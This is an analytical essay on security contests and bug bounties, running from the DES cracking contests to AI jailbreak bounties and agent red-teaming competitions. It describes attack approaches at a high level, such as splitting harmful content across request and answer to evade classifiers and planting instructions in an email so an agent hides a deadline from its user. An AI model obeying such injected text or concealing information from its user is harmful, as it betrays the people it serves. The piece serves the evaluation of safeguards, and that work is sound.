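The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, was weak because its keys were only 56 bits long. That allowed 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. An attacker who tried them all was certain to find the right one, so a contest could measure only how long the search took and how much it cost. RSA Laboratories began holding such contests in 1997.

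| Date | Who searched for the key | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Volunteers with thousands of computers | 96 days |
| Early 1998 | Volunteers with tens of thousands of computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, with one purpose-built machine | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | The same machine and a worldwide network of volunteers | Nearly 23 hours |

Smid (2021) reports in *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* that people disagreed after the first contest about whether a real attacker could gather that much computing power. O'Reilly reported that the volunteer teams had included up to 22,000 people. To settle the question, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built its machine for less than $250,000. It wanted to counter officials' claims that reading one DES message would take months on networks costing many millions of dollars.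 A single machine also avoided a problem raised by Whitfield Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, who pointed out that nobody could hide a vast Internet collaboration, so nobody could use one to read secret messages.

The winning time involved some luck. At 88 billion keys a second, the machine had tried only about a quarter of the possible keys after 56 hours. An average search would have taken almost five days, and the longest nine and a half. This hardly weakens the result, since even nine days is far too short for a message that had to stay secret for years.

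In October 1999 the US standards agency NIST announced that it could no longer support ordinary DES for many uses. It told agencies to adopt Triple DES, which applies the cipher three times, and it withdrew the old standard completely in 2005. The contests were only part of the reason. NIST had said in 1993 that it would consider alternatives, and it decided to develop a replacement in January 1997, before anyone had won the first contest. Schneier, the critic of cracking contests, said in the foundation's announcement that experts had known for years that such a machine was possible, and that the news was that someone could build it so cheaply with ordinary technology. After the contest, officials could no longer dispute that such a machine was possible.

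The US government had also tried private review. In 1993 it announced a secret cipher, SKIPJACK, for a scheme that let officials recover the keys to encrypted messages. It asked five outside experts to examine the cipher, and they found no significant risk that a shortcut attack would break it. Smid, who led NIST's work on the replacement for DES, recalls that their report changed few minds. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the key-recovery protocol, which was separate from the cipher the panel had reviewed. To replace DES, NIST invited cryptographers from around the world to submit designs and evaluate each other's. It had no money to pay them, and the winner received only the honour of having designed the standard.

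### The music industry's challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to break six anti-piracy technologies. Four were watermarks, changes to a recording that listeners can't hear but a device can detect. For each watermark, entrants received one song in both original and watermarked versions, and a second song in its watermarked version only. They had about three weeks to make the second song's watermark undetectable without spoiling the sound. An online server checked their entries.

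A team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten took part. Craver, McGregor and colleagues report in *Reading Between the Lines* that the server accepted the team's attacks on all four watermarks. People disagreed about whether the attacks had damaged the sound too much, although one attack later passed a test with expert listeners.

The team could hardly test the other two technologies. The server for one rejected even the examples that SDMI had supplied as correct, and SDMI never repaired it. For the other, SDMI provided no music to examine. If nobody had reported breaking these two, that would not have shown that they worked. In all six cases, entrants also had less information than a real pirate would have had. The team found a patent that appeared to describe one of the watermarks, so keeping its design from entrants had achieved little.

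SDMI offered the successful entrants a small cash payment to share, but only if they gave up all rights to discuss their findings. Felten's team turned the money down so that it could publish. Entrants had accepted an online agreement when they downloaded the music. According to Stereophile's *SDMI Applies Legal Pressure to Suppress Hacks*, a lawyer for SDMI warned the team in April 2001 that disclosing what it had learned could lead to action under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US copyright law. On 26 April, Felten (2001) told a conference in Pittsburgh that the team would not present its paper, although the reviewers had enthusiastically recommended it.

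Copies of the paper were already on the Internet by then. The team presented the work that August. According to IT World Canada, Felten called this only a partial victory because he expected the organisations to keep trying to suppress such research. The threat had delayed the talk by less than four months and brought news coverage to a technical paper. It also gave researchers a reason to check whether an invitation to attack a product included permission to publish, which safe harbour terms are now meant to make clear.

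### From contests to standing bounties

In October 1995 the software company Netscape began offering cash for reports of serious security flaws in a test version of its web browser. Bramah had offered its prize to advertise a product it considered secure, but Netscape expected people to find flaws and wanted to hear about them before the final release.

Other browser makers followed slowly. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, started a bounty in 2004 with rewards of $500, and Google started one for Chrome in 2010. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd then began running programmes for other organisations, which made bounties practical for companies without a large security team.

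The US Department of Defense ran a bug bounty pilot in 2016, called Hack the Pentagon, on some of its public websites. About 1,400 people registered, and they found 138 valid flaws in under a month. The pilot cost about $150,000, roughly half of which went to the participants. Ash Carter, who headed the department as Secretary of Defense, said a comparable outside audit would have cost more than $1 million, but nobody carried out such an audit to compare the results.

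Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013) made a more careful comparison in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, which examined three years of the Chrome and Firefox bounties.

| | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | About $580,000 | About $570,000 |
| Rewards paid | 501 | 190 |
| Average reward | About $1,160 | About $3,000 |
| Share of patched flaws in security advisories that came from the bounty | 28% | 24% |

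Each bounty programme paid a little over $500 a day in rewards, and Finifter and colleagues estimated that one member of a browser security team cost about the same, including overheads. Each programme found more flaws than even the most productive employee, so they concluded that the programmes were good value. The comparison counts only rewards, though, and companies also need staff to check reports and fix the flaws. About three-quarters of the patched flaws came from other sources, so the bounties could not have replaced the security teams' work.

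Chrome's bug bounty paid for more than twice as many flaws as Firefox's, for almost the same total. Firefox paid a fixed amount per flaw, while Chrome usually paid less but occasionally gave a very large reward. This suggests that the chance of a large reward attracts people more cheaply than a high fixed reward. But the browsers also differed in design and in how many flaws they contained, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the rewards.

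Most successful participants in either programme had received only one reward, and the work rarely paid as much as a full-time job. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, the study of bounty rules discussed earlier, found that each researcher can expect to discover only a limited number of flaws in a given programme, which helps explain why companies still need many participants. Someone with different skills may find flaws that the first person would have missed. An organiser that keeps inviting the same twenty experts should therefore expect fewer reports over time, even if many flaws remain.

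### Whether the flaws run out

If a product has a fixed number of flaws and its owner repairs each one reported, new flaws should become harder to find. The evidence for this is mixed. Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, examined public records of software flaws and could not rule out that people kept finding them at a constant rate for years. A constant rate would mean there were so many flaws that repairs barely reduced the number left.

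*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) found that the security of the operating system OpenBSD improved slowly over seven and a half years. The study separated flaws present at the start from those introduced by later code. Reports of the older flaws became less frequent, but half of these flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. OpenBSD's developers were known for their attention to security, so ordinary software may well improve more slowly.

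A company that receives fewer reports also needs to know whether people are still looking for flaws, because the rate would fall too if the best researchers had left for a newer programme with flaws that are easier to find.

### What carries over to AI

The lessons about rules and rewards apply to AI with little change. A developer whose jailbreak bounty covers only typed questions could be as poorly prepared for other attacks as the safe-makers were in 1865. An AI company that pays for jailbreaks only if the finders stay silent may find, as SDMI did, that its most successful critics refuse the money.

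The economics carry over less well to AI because they depend on the nature of software flaws. Usually a researcher can send the company an input that triggers the flaw every time. An engineer then finds the faulty code, changes it and runs the input again to confirm the repair. Some software flaws appear only intermittently, but this is normal for AI models. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next.

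This makes both the report and the repair harder to confirm. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, a company that tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing only refusals and wrongly rejecting the report. After a repair, the company would need about 300 failed attempts in a row to conclude, by the rule of three, that the same prompt now works less than 1% of the time. OpenAI's 50% threshold for prompt injections avoids part of this problem but excludes less reliable attacks.

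There may also be no faulty line of code to change. A developer can train the model to refuse the reported prompt, but a reworded version may still work, and the training may make the model refuse harmless requests too. Adding a classifier is closer to a software patch, because the developer can update it without retraining the main model. But the classifier judges whether a request resembles something harmful, so it can miss a new variation.

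Without a discrete fault, it is also hard to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw. A software company can usually check whether one repair stops both attacks, but an AI company has to decide whether two jailbreaks are different techniques or versions of one, and that decision determines who gets paid. Schechter's lower limit on the cost of breaking a system also becomes harder to apply, because it depends on telling flaws apart.

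Ozment and Schechter could study the same body of old code for seven and a half years. But AI developers often replace their models within months, and each new model may bring back old weaknesses or introduce new ones. A year of falling reports may therefore cover several models, so readers can infer little from it about how many jailbreaks remain in the newest one.

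## Bounties on a single AI safeguard

A company that runs a bounty on one AI safeguard can keep it unchanged while people attack it. Everyone faces the same model, questions and pass mark, so this kind of bounty is more like an experiment than a permanent bounty is. But the organiser can't control how hard people try. Anthropic has published results from several bounties on its Constitutional Classifiers. OpenAI has run similar bounties on its biology safeguards, but its announcements don't include results.

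### How the classifiers stop an answer

In the version that outsiders first attacked, each time the model wrote a token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system cut the answer off. Anthropic also trained the input classifier to block requests for disguised answers, because the output classifier couldn't see the question and might not recognise what a coded answer was about.

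The system may cut an answer off too late. Anthropic checked a later version on 10,000 answers to automated attacks and found 117 cases, or about 1.2%, in which the user would have seen something harmful before the system cut the answer off.

A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless answers. For the first bounty, Anthropic prioritized robustness, and its prototype would have refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. So participants were attacking a much stricter safeguard than Anthropic could have offered to customers.

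### The first bounty

Anthropic invited 405 people from 800 applications, based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. They included professors, experienced contractors and newcomers. Anthropic told them how the system was designed, so Schneier's complaint about contests that hide the design doesn't apply.

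The ten questions were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To score the answers participants obtained, Anthropic put the same questions to a model without safety training and turned its answers into a checklist of important details. A language model then marked each submission against the checklist. An answer passed if it earned at least half the score of a typical unrestricted answer. For most of the programme, participants could learn which of their answers had passed and resubmit once.

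Participants sent in 113 reports, and Anthropic excluded 28, mostly because they were invalid or off topic. None of the remaining 85 passed on all ten questions, although nine passed on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unrestricted model gave, no report passed on more than five questions, and no participant passed on more than six, even with all their reports combined. Anthropic still paid $95,000, because rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

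The choice of questions affected these results. Only four reports had a passing answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 had one to the easiest. With easier questions, the same work might have produced a universal jailbreak.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic did not count it as a defeat of the classifiers, because a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer. That is reasonable for a study of classifiers, but an attacker can benefit from a failure in any part of the system, so the finding of "no universal jailbreak" is a little weaker as a claim about the whole system.

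The figure of more than 3,000 hours comes from the low end of an estimate. Anthropic divided its usage logs into time slots and counted a slot as work if the participant sent at least one prompt. It chose the length of the slots so that the totals matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave a central estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The participants may have exaggerated their hours, which would make all three figures too high.

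At the central estimate, the payments come to about $20 an hour, far below the $125 that Schneier thought a competent analyst cost in 1998. However, the chance of a larger reward may have attracted people whose time is worth more.

The hours also varied in what they tested. Anthropic replayed a sample of the participants' prompts against four versions of the system:

| Version | Prompts that got a passing answer |
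|---|---|
| Model without safety training | About 16% |
| Model with safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The classifiers clearly helped. But even the model without safety training gave passing answers to only 16% of the prompts, probably because participants trying to get past the classifiers had changed the questions so much that the answers were no longer useful. Some of the best-scoring reports used innocent-sounding questions or very long answers that happened to earn points on the checklist. Anthropic concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading. If so, they obtained less harmful help than the reports suggest and put less work into defeating the classifiers than the hours suggest.

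### Seven days open to the public

The February 2025 demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. Anthropic opened it on 3 February without a prize. On 5 February, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

In all, 13,960 people tried the demo and spent more than 10,000 hours on it. Anthropic based its main figures on the 339 who passed at least one level, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours, an average of 11 hours each. The others averaged roughly half an hour, so leaving them out gives a fairer picture of serious effort.

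Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged the team's jailbreak universal. It judged another entrant's borderline because he had to feed the model parts of one answer and make substantial changes for some questions. It ruled that the other two did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Only two of the four qualified for the advertised prizes, but Anthropic paid all four, a total of $55,000.

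The first five days probably passed without a winner mainly because few people had had time to finish, rather than because the safeguard was strong. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four winners needed at least an estimated 33 hours, and the average was 50. Someone who started on the first day and worked seven hours a day would reach 33 hours on the fifth. A demo that closed after five days would therefore have ended with no winner.

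Nobody can tell how much the prize contributed, because the entrants who passed may have started for fun on the first day or for the money on the third. To measure a prize's effect, an organiser would have to run the same test with and without one.

The software that judged the answers also made mistakes. Anthropic had Claude compare each answer with one from an unrestricted model, but Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that rerunning a corrected grader would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions. That share is small, but a few submissions can change the result of a contest with four winners. Most entrants whose answers Claude refused to grade tried again, and Anthropic regraded the work of two people who had passed the seventh level but not the eighth.

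Passing answers were usually less detailed than those of an unrestricted model. On the sixth question, for example, they averaged 6.0 points against 9.6 for unrestricted answers, though on the second question they scored higher, at 4.8 against 4.4. Anthropic took the usual drop in detail as a sign that jailbreaks make a model less capable, but it acknowledged that entrants moved on once they passed and had no reason to improve their answers.

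### What counts as universal

The four rulings depended on the word "universal", which organisers define in different ways. Anthropic's paper on the first bounty calls a jailbreak universal if it works reliably on the "vast majority" of questions in a subject, yet the bounty required all ten. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a universal jailbreak as a single input that works consistently. Anthropic's rulings in the demo were looser than HackerOne's definition. Anthropic objected to substantial changes between questions, which implies that it accepted minor ones. It published enough about its rulings for readers who disagree with them to count the successes differently.

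On the day the demo opened, Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, said he was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a technique that works on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The results of the first bounty partly support him. Nine reports got at least half the detail on seven or more questions, but all nine count as failures in the headline result.

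Anthropic's reply, in effect, is that making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs reliable help with most of them. Its paper illustrates this with a simple model. A project consists of a number of steps, and one failure ruins it. With a fully detailed answer, the novice completes a step 95% of the time, and with half the detail 50% of the time. Suppose the novice does as well as the best participant in the bounty and gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half on the rest. The average chance of completing a step is then

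0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

In a 50-step project, a novice with an unrestricted AI model is (0.95/0.77)^50, or about 36,000, times as likely to succeed as one who faces the classifiers. In a five-step project, the novice is less than three times as likely to succeed. Anthropic calls this mathematical model illustrative and points out that real people can recover from a mistake by asking another question, which would reduce the protection.

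Willison and Anthropic therefore disagree mainly about how much help an attacker needs. If an attacker needs dozens of answers over several weeks, a universal jailbreak is the right thing to look for, but if two or three answers would remove the hardest obstacle, a partial jailbreak could be just as dangerous. Anthropic concedes in its safeguards report that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little guidance, but says it considers such threats less likely.

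A bounty's organizers could serve readers with either view by publishing how many people passed one question, two questions and so on, as Anthropic did for the first bounty and the demo. Readers who care about partial jailbreaks can then look at those figures instead of the headline result.

### Do the two results conflict?

The results of the first bounty and the public demo are compatible, so they don't show that the public found what the invited experts had missed. The bounty produced no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours. By the rule of three, this puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of universal jailbreaks at 3/3,000, or one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the demo's 3,700 hours would produce 3.7 on average, and the demo produced one. If the bounty instead took 4,720 hours, the central estimate, the expected number falls to about 2.4, which is also compatible with the demo's result.

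If both systems were equally hard to break and the two events together produced one universal jailbreak, the chance that it would come from the demo would be 3,700 in 6,700, or 55%, so that outcome is not surprising.

Counting all four entrants who passed every level makes the gap look larger. Under the same assumptions, all four would come from the demo about 9% of the time, or 4% with the higher estimate of hours. But this compares different achievements, because each report in the first bounty was judged as a single technique, while demo entrants could change techniques between levels.

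Hours are not independent trials either, so counting people may be better. With no success among 183 people, the upper limit is 3/183, or 1.6% per person. At that rate, 339 people would produce up to 5.6 successes, so even four successes would be compatible with the limit. This comparison is also flawed, because Anthropic selected the 339 for having already passed a level.

The two events also differed in ways that no calculation can correct for:

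| | First bounty | Demo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants counted | 183 active, from 405 invited | 339 who passed a level, from 13,960 |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Pass mark, compared with an unrestricted answer | 50% | From 42% to 91%, depending on the question |
| Feedback | Usually one resubmission | Repeated verdicts from an automated grader |
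| Top prize | $15,000 | None for two days, then $20,000 |
| Passed every question | Nobody | Four, one with a universal jailbreak |

The biggest difference is probably in the classifiers. The prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic then reworked the design, and a version covering chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. A safeguard that lets more harmless questions through usually lets more attacks through too. Anthropic reported similar robustness for the reworked design in automated tests, but participants in the first bounty never attacked it.

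The feedback also made the demo easier. The successful entrants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question. The pass marks made the demo harder, since seven of the eight were above 50%. The two events differed in so many ways, some making the demo easier and others making it harder, that comparing them can't show which system was stronger.

### From the May 2025 bounty to the 2026 successor

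Anthropic began another private bounty in May 2025 on an updated version of the classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It offered up to $25,000 and ended the round on 18 May. Four days later it released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind and moved the participants to the new model.

The first public account of the results, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), was vague. Published with the release, it says that the bounty and other red-teaming revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks" and that the company found remedies for them. The accompanying safeguards report gives detailed figures for the February demo but warns that the demo tested different classifiers. The deployed classifiers were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to defeat.

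The same report estimates that a successful attacker who wins a top reward of $26,000 for 50 hours of work would earn $520 an hour, but only someone sure to succeed could expect that rate. The 339 serious entrants in the demo averaged about $15 an hour. An expert deciding whether to take part would expect something between the two figures.

More precise numbers appeared in January 2026, when Anthropic published a paper on a successor called Constitutional Classifiers++. The paper reports that red-teamers found 13 high-risk flaws in the earlier design on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A flaw counts as high-risk if one attack gets at least half the detail on more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the attackers' account. The paper doesn't name the bounty that produced these results, but the model and the type of classifier match those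 in the May bounty. It is unclear how many of the flaws Anthropic knew about when it released Opus 4.

The attacks all worked because the earlier classifiers checked requests and answers separately, so an attacker could spread something harmful across the two without either looking dangerous alone. The successor uses an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. Running it on everything would take 50% more compute than the earlier design. Anthropic therefore added a first check that needs little compute, a *linear probe*, which looks for signs of harmful content in the calculations the main model has already made while writing its answer. Only the roughly 5.5% of traffic that looks suspicious goes on to the exchange classifier.

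Anthropic tested four designs in similar bounties:

| Design | Model guarded | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws that worked on all eight questions | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | Claude Opus 4 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
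| Final version, with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final version, red-teamers found one high-risk flaw, which took its finder 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. Anthropic describes this version as the most robust of the four. It does have the lowest rate of high-risk flaws per attempt, about a quarter of the earlier design's, but the counts are small. If the final version were no better than the earlier design, red-teamers would find 3.7 high-risk flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would still have about a 12% chance of finding one or none. They would find 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, with about a 32% chance of finding none. These calculations treat attempts as independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

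The new safeguard uses about 29 times less computation than the earlier design. Anthropic measured this reduction directly, so it is much better established than any gain in strength. The bounty results are consistent with the new safeguard being no weaker, and they offer some evidence that it is stronger.

Changes to the rules make the comparison even harder. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones and their marking schemes for practice. It raised the top reward to $35,000, paid extra for more detailed answers and cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. The practice material and larger prize should have made universal jailbreaks more likely, so their absence is more impressive. But the lower rewards for partial success may have led people to abandon attacks that would have counted as high-risk, or not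 to report them.

Anthropic counted only the prompts of participants whom the classifiers had blocked more than 5% of the time, because some people might have been using their free access for other purposes. The 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours average almost two a minute, which suggests that many were small variations or came from automated tools.

According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version in 569,000 attempts, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore end without a winner even when the safeguard can be broken. The footnote doesn't include how long the experts took, so it's unclear whether the bounty participants lacked skill, tools or time. Likewise, the bounty's failure to produce a universal jailbreak for the final version is little evidence that it would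 withstand better-equipped attackers.

Anthropic's shorter public account, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says that a bounty on the first generation produced one universal jailbreak, which presumably refers to the demo. It doesn't mention the four found later or the experts' success against the two-stage version. It also presents the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% improvement on the original system, based on the research version's rate of 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% that the paper lists for the earlier deployed design, the improvement is about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused even less.

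The post correctly said that no red-teamer had "yet" discovered a universal jailbreak for the final version. Anthropic has continued to pay for attacks on its deployed classifiers through its private programme. A bounty on Claude Fable 5's safeguards became part of a public dispute in June 2026.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI uses a similar arrangement to protect its models against biological misuse. According to Anthropic, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject such as biology, and a second one that uses more compute examines those that do. OpenAI has invited outsiders to attack its biology safeguards four times since July 2025.

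| Target | Start of testing | Questions | Top reward | Other rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | 29 July 2025 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | $10,000 for passing all ten with several prompts; smaller awards at OpenAI's discretion |
| GPT-5 | 16 September 2025 | Ten, on biology and chemistry | $25,000 | As for ChatGPT agent |
| GPT-5.5, in the Codex desktop app only | 28 April 2026 | Five, on biology | $25,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |
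| GPT-5.6 and later models | Continuing programme, announced 9 July 2026 | A fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 | At OpenAI's discretion |

In the first three rounds, OpenAI offered the top reward only to the first person who got every question answered with a single prompt. The single-prompt requirement is stricter than Anthropic's criterion, which allows small changes between questions. Rewarding only the first person also gives others less reason to continue if they suspect that someone else is close to winning.

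OpenAI's later *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required the prompt to work "without prompting moderation", so an attack failed if it set off the company's monitoring. The bounty therefore tested both whether the model refused harmful requests and whether OpenAI detected attacks. This is realistic, since a real attacker would also want to avoid notice. But if nobody won, outsiders couldn't tell which of the two safeguards had stopped the attacks.

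The GPT-5.5 round kept this condition but halved the number of questions, which can make a universal jailbreak much easier to find. If a technique has an 80% chance of working on each question independently, it will work on all ten questions about 11% of the time and on all five about 33%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) also drops the fixed $10,000 reward for people who needed several prompts. Someone who found the kind of partial jailbreak that worried Willison would be paid only at OpenAI's discretion.

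Testing of GPT-5.5 ran from 28 April to 27 July, according to heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. It covered only one desktop application, so the results would not necessarily apply to the same model in ChatGPT.

OpenAI chose the participants in every round. It invited people from a list of trusted biology red-teamers and accepted applications from others with experience in AI red-teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. For the ChatGPT agent round, OpenAI asked applicants for their affiliation, a short track record and a 150-word plan. Vetting makes sense when participants are trying to get a model to explain dangerous biology. But the strength of the test then depends on whom the company admitted, and none of the four announcements gives the number of participants.

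Participants also had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the first three rounds covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Winners therefore needed permission to describe their results, as did anyone who believed OpenAI had wrongly rejected their jailbreak. Anthropic's private bounties also restrict participants, but the company later published the number of people or attempts, the number of successes and its criteria for counting them.

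OpenAI announced the ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 bounties after releasing the products, so the results could help it improve the safeguards but came too late to inform the original decision to release. Anthropic's first bounty and its May 2025 round instead tested classifiers it had not yet deployed.

OpenAI had a year of testing to report on when it announced the permanent programme, but it did not mention a winner, a partial award or a number of hours. The same text has also replaced the original GPT-5.5 announcement on OpenAI's website.

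The outcome can't be inferred from the higher reward. In Schechter's scheme, a developer raises the reward when reports stop coming in, so the increase might mean that nobody had won. OpenAI might equally have raised it because its newer models are more capable in biology and a jailbreak would do more harm, or because it wanted to match or outbid Anthropic's $35,000. Publishing the numbers of participants, hours and successes would settle the question.

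## Large public attack competitions

In a public competition, the same crowd attacks models from many companies under the same rules, so the organiser can compare the models. A bounty that tests only one safeguard doesn't allow this comparison.

Roughly 2,500 people took part in the 2023 Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, according to Stormrae (2026), a company that runs its own contests. HackAPrompt, a prompt-injection contest, began the same year. Its organisers later ran the human part of a study that compared human and automated attacks.

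The number of entrants is a poor measure of how hard people tried. Stormrae presented its 2026 contest as a new benchmark for public red-teaming because 14,959 people entered. They sent 64,526 prompts, about four each, and five people succeeded. In the two competitions that provide the best evidence, the average participant made hundreds of attempts.

### The Agent Red Teaming Challenge

Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, runs an online contest platform called the Arena. It opened in September 2024 with $40,000 in prizes for jailbreaking as many chatbots as possible, as Dziemian (2024) announced in *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024*. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge followed from 8 March to 6 April 2025. It tested agents, which can cause harm through their actions as well as their answers.

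*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 44 scenarios in which participants had to make an AI agent with simulated tools break its rules. One agent worked as a medical clerk, and the goal was to get another patient's records. Another sold insulin, and participants had to make it sell at least 1,250 vials at ten times the legal maximum price. They could attack by chatting with the agent or by planting instructions in material it read. New scenarios appeared each week.

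The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers. Several of the models were unreleased, and participants didn't know which one they were attacking. An automated judge gave the first verdict on each attack, and participants could appeal to human experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also sponsored the contest. Its US counterpart joined as a co-judge, but Gray Swan (2025) announced this only on 2 April, four days before the contest ended. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind co-sponsored the contest, but unlike developers running private bounties, they did not have the final say on whether an attack had worked.

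The prize pool grew from about $130,000 at launch to $171,800. Most of it rewarded people for the number of successful attacks, for speed or for breaking a model first. Gray Swan also reserved $5,000 for newcomers and $10,000 for people who found harmless requests that the agents wrongly refused, a problem most bounties ignore. Gray Swan and the UK institute also offered fast-tracked job interviews to the ten people with the most successful attacks, so recruitment was an open aim of the competition.

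Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. Participants broke every model on every type of forbidden behaviour. Claude models were the hardest to break.

Zou and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% per user session. Attacks planted in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed into the chat. One session could probably contain many attempts, and only 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million).

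Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours when tested with one attack per behaviour, and most did so on nearly all behaviours when tested with ten. These figures apply to an attacker who already has some of the contest's best attacks, so they are not comparable with the success rates of people starting from nothing.

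More capable models were not reliably harder to break. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities, but attacks on them succeeded at very different rates. If greater capability alone doesn't make a model robust, a company can't assume that its next model will resist these attacks.

### Hijacking an agent without the user noticing

A later Arena competition tested only planted instructions, known as indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes its 41 scenarios. In one, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The participant controls the text of a single marketing email and has to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so that the user suspects nothing.

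In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program determined whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final message on criteria such as concealment. The message had to score more than 7 out of 10 on each criterion. Gray Swan chose this threshold from experience with earlier contests and did not test it on the new data, so a slightly different threshold might have changed the number of successes.

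The contest covered 13 models. Gray Swan gave them different random names for each participant and listed them alphabetically by those names. This kept participants from singling out a famous company's model. It also varied which model came first on the list and was therefore selected by default.

The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000. Participants attacked four scenarios in a pilot, then the other 37 over two weeks. Excluding the pilot, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%. Participants broke Gemini in all 37 scenarios and Claude Opus in 13.

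| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect prompt injection competition |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Attempts per participant | About 900 | 585 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes as a share of attempts | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Prize money per participant | About $86 | About $86 |
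| Prize money per success | About $2.80 | About $4.60 |

The 3.2% success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack and look at the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. Counting only submitted attempts, the success rate is 12.8%.

### Why the successes kept coming

For every model, successful attacks rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, so late attempts worked about as often as early ones. In a software bounty, where the company fixes each reported flaw, this would suggest a huge supply of flaws.

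In this contest, one technique could succeed repeatedly. Gray Swan removed exact duplicates but counted slightly reworded attacks, and the models presumably stayed the same throughout. One participant supplied 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The straight line therefore shows that attacks kept working, but not that people kept finding new ones. For several models, the line became steeper between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that people may have discovered effective techniques around then and reused them.

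Other effects may have cancelled out. Participants' success rate should have risen as they gained experience and fallen as they used up the easy scenarios. The second week also brought new scenarios. These influences can't be separated using the contest's results, but the absence of any levelling off is bad news for developers, because a system that lets through even 0.5% of attacks offers little protection against an attacker who can keep trying.

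### Fifty people did most of the work

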